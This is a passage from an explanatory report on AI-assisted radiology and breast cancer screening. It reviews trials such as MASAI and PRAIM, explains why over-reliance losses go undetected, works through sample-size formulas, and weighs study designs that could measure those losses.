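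The newest claim comes from Yesil (2026), who writes in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that clinicians who used Aidoc's First Read software to draft reports had 45% fewer clinically significant discrepancies for CT scans and 31% fewer for chest X-rays, in an evaluation of more than 20,000 images. Yesil names no published paper or funder, and does not explain who judged the discrepancies or what the AI-drafted reports were compared with. Until those details are available, a hospital should give the figures little weight.

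### Studies that found no benefit

The breast specialists in the July study gained little or nothing. Their detection rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76 per 1,000, which was not a statistically significant difference, but there were too few cancers to rule out a modest improvement. The head-scan study by Savage and colleagues is a clearer example of software that did not help in routine work, because reports took slightly longer and accuracy did not change.

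Sánchez describes a randomised trial outside imaging, in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like the radiologists in the prostate MRI experiment, the physicians evidently failed to use much good advice.

An average can also stay the same because gains on some cases offset losses on others, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A hospital that sees no benefit should therefore find out whether its radiologists are ignoring the software or whether it is improving their readings for some patients and worsening them for others.

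### Why trials seldom measure the loss

Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 women screened have a cancer that a reader could find, and that the software misses 10% of those cancers, or 50. If readers' sensitivity for those 50 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss 16 more cancers. In MASAI, detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, or by 140 cancers per 100,000. Detection could easily have risen by that much even if readers missed those 16, as long as the software helped them find 156 others.

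MASAI's interval cancer rate would not have shown the loss either. If all 16 cancers had become interval cancers, the rate of 1.76 per 1,000 would have risen by about 9%, but the trial could not rule out an overall increase of up to 18%. Gains elsewhere would also have hidden this increase.

To measure the loss, researchers have to look separately at the cancers that the software misses. With two groups of readers, one with AI and one without, the number of these cancers needed in each group is approximately

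n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the readers' sensitivity without AI and p₂ their sensitivity with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 71% to 39%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.206 + 0.238) / 0.32² ≈ 34

At 50 missed cancers per 100,000 mammograms, 34 cancers take 68,000 mammograms in each group.

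| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers missed by the software, per group | Mammograms in total |
|---|---|---|
| 71% to 39% | 34 | 136,000 |
| 71% to 61% | about 350 | 1.4 million |

Detecting a fall of 10 points requires about ten times as many mammograms as detecting a fall of 32, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. MASAI, with about 106,000 women, would have had around 26 of these cancers in each group. Even with the software's scores for everyone, it would have had only about a 70% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one in the NHS experiment, and very little chance of detecting a smaller one.

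The formula treats every reading as independent, but one radiologist may be much more easily reassured than another. If different radiologists work in the two groups, the required sample size has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of these cancers per reader and r measures how similar one reader's results are to each other. With five cancers per reader and an r of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the requirement rises from 136,000 mammograms to about 190,000. Having the same radiologists work in both groups, as MASAI did, reduces this problem.

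The assumption that software misses 10% of cancers is reasonable for those found at screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites studies in which MASAI's software gave its top score to 87–90% of these cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports 93.5% for a newer version. Fewer misses make the loss harder to study. If the software misses 6.5% of cancers instead of 10%, the number of mammograms needed rises from 136,000 to about 209,000.

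The software gave its top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so including interval cancers would add many more misses. But according to Lång and colleagues, only 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Most of the others were probably too faint for a reader to find even without AI, so AI could not have caused the reader to miss them.

Enriched test sets also contain few cancers that the AI misses, unless researchers select them on purpose. The experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* had 95 cancers among 220 patients, and the AI missed eight of them.

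### Designs that could measure it

The easiest improvement is to run the software on the comparison group's mammograms after the trial, when it can no longer influence anyone. MASAI's researchers are doing this. Their leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that they will test whether AI reduced false alarms on low-risk mammograms and misses on high-risk ones. They could use the same data to check whether AI increased misses on the low-risk mammograms, which is the question the laboratory studies raise. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

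PRAIM already has the software's classification for every woman, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years. If unaided radiologists found 71% of the detectable cancers among mammograms tagged normal, the comparison group had about 35 such cancers, just enough to detect a loss as large as the one in the NHS experiment. Detecting a smaller loss would require pooling PRAIM with other studies.

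Pooling the studies is also difficult. A "normal" tag in PRAIM covers about 57% of mammograms, while a score below 10 in MASAI covers about 90%, so a cancer counted as missed by the software in one study might not be counted as missed in the other. MASAI also removed the second reader, and PRAIM did not. Researchers would need the original scores to apply one definition throughout, and would have to estimate the effect separately for each workflow before combining the results.

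A very large trial could avoid some of this. England's National Health Service has begun recruiting for one, EDITH, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half the women are screened without AI, 9 in every 1,000 have cancer (as in recent NHS figures), and the software misses 10% of cancers, it would miss about 315 in each group, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 60%. But the researchers would have to run the software on both groups and wait for the missed cancers to appear.

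Inserting known cases into ordinary work takes far fewer mammograms. Evans and colleagues did this in 2013 to study prevalence, and the same method could test over-reliance. A screening service would choose cancers that its software misses but most unaided readers find, and add them to the worklist under fictitious names. Half the readings would include the AI output. Detecting the larger fall takes 68 such readings. If the service added five cases per 1,000 mammograms, which would roughly double the prevalence to 1%, it would reach that number after 13,600 mammograms instead of 136,000, and it would know about every miss immediately.

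At that rate, the software would have missed more than half of all the cancers in the worklist, and attentive radiologists might notice and stop trusting it. To avoid this, the service would have to add cases more slowly or also add cancers that the software detects. It would also need the radiologists' consent in advance and a reliable way to remove the fictitious patients before anyone sent out a letter. Radiologists who know that test cases are coming may be more careful than usual, so the result would probably understate the loss.

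Big trials and sets of inserted cases are impractical for comparing many displays. Four designs would need four groups, and the differences between designs are likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. Lay participants could still be useful for this, as in the Warwick comparison of four messages.

The students might eliminate the design that would have worked best for radiologists. If the two groups' rankings were unrelated, the students' favourite among four designs would be the radiologists' best only one time in four. Keeping the students' top two would raise the chance of retaining the radiologists' best design to one in two. A sensible programme would therefore use lay participants to discard designs that are clearly bad for reasons that should apply to everyone, such as a message that people misread. It would then test at least two of the remaining designs on radiologists,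 with an unaided baseline and many cancers that the software misses. It would insert cases into live work only for the design that a hospital intends to use.
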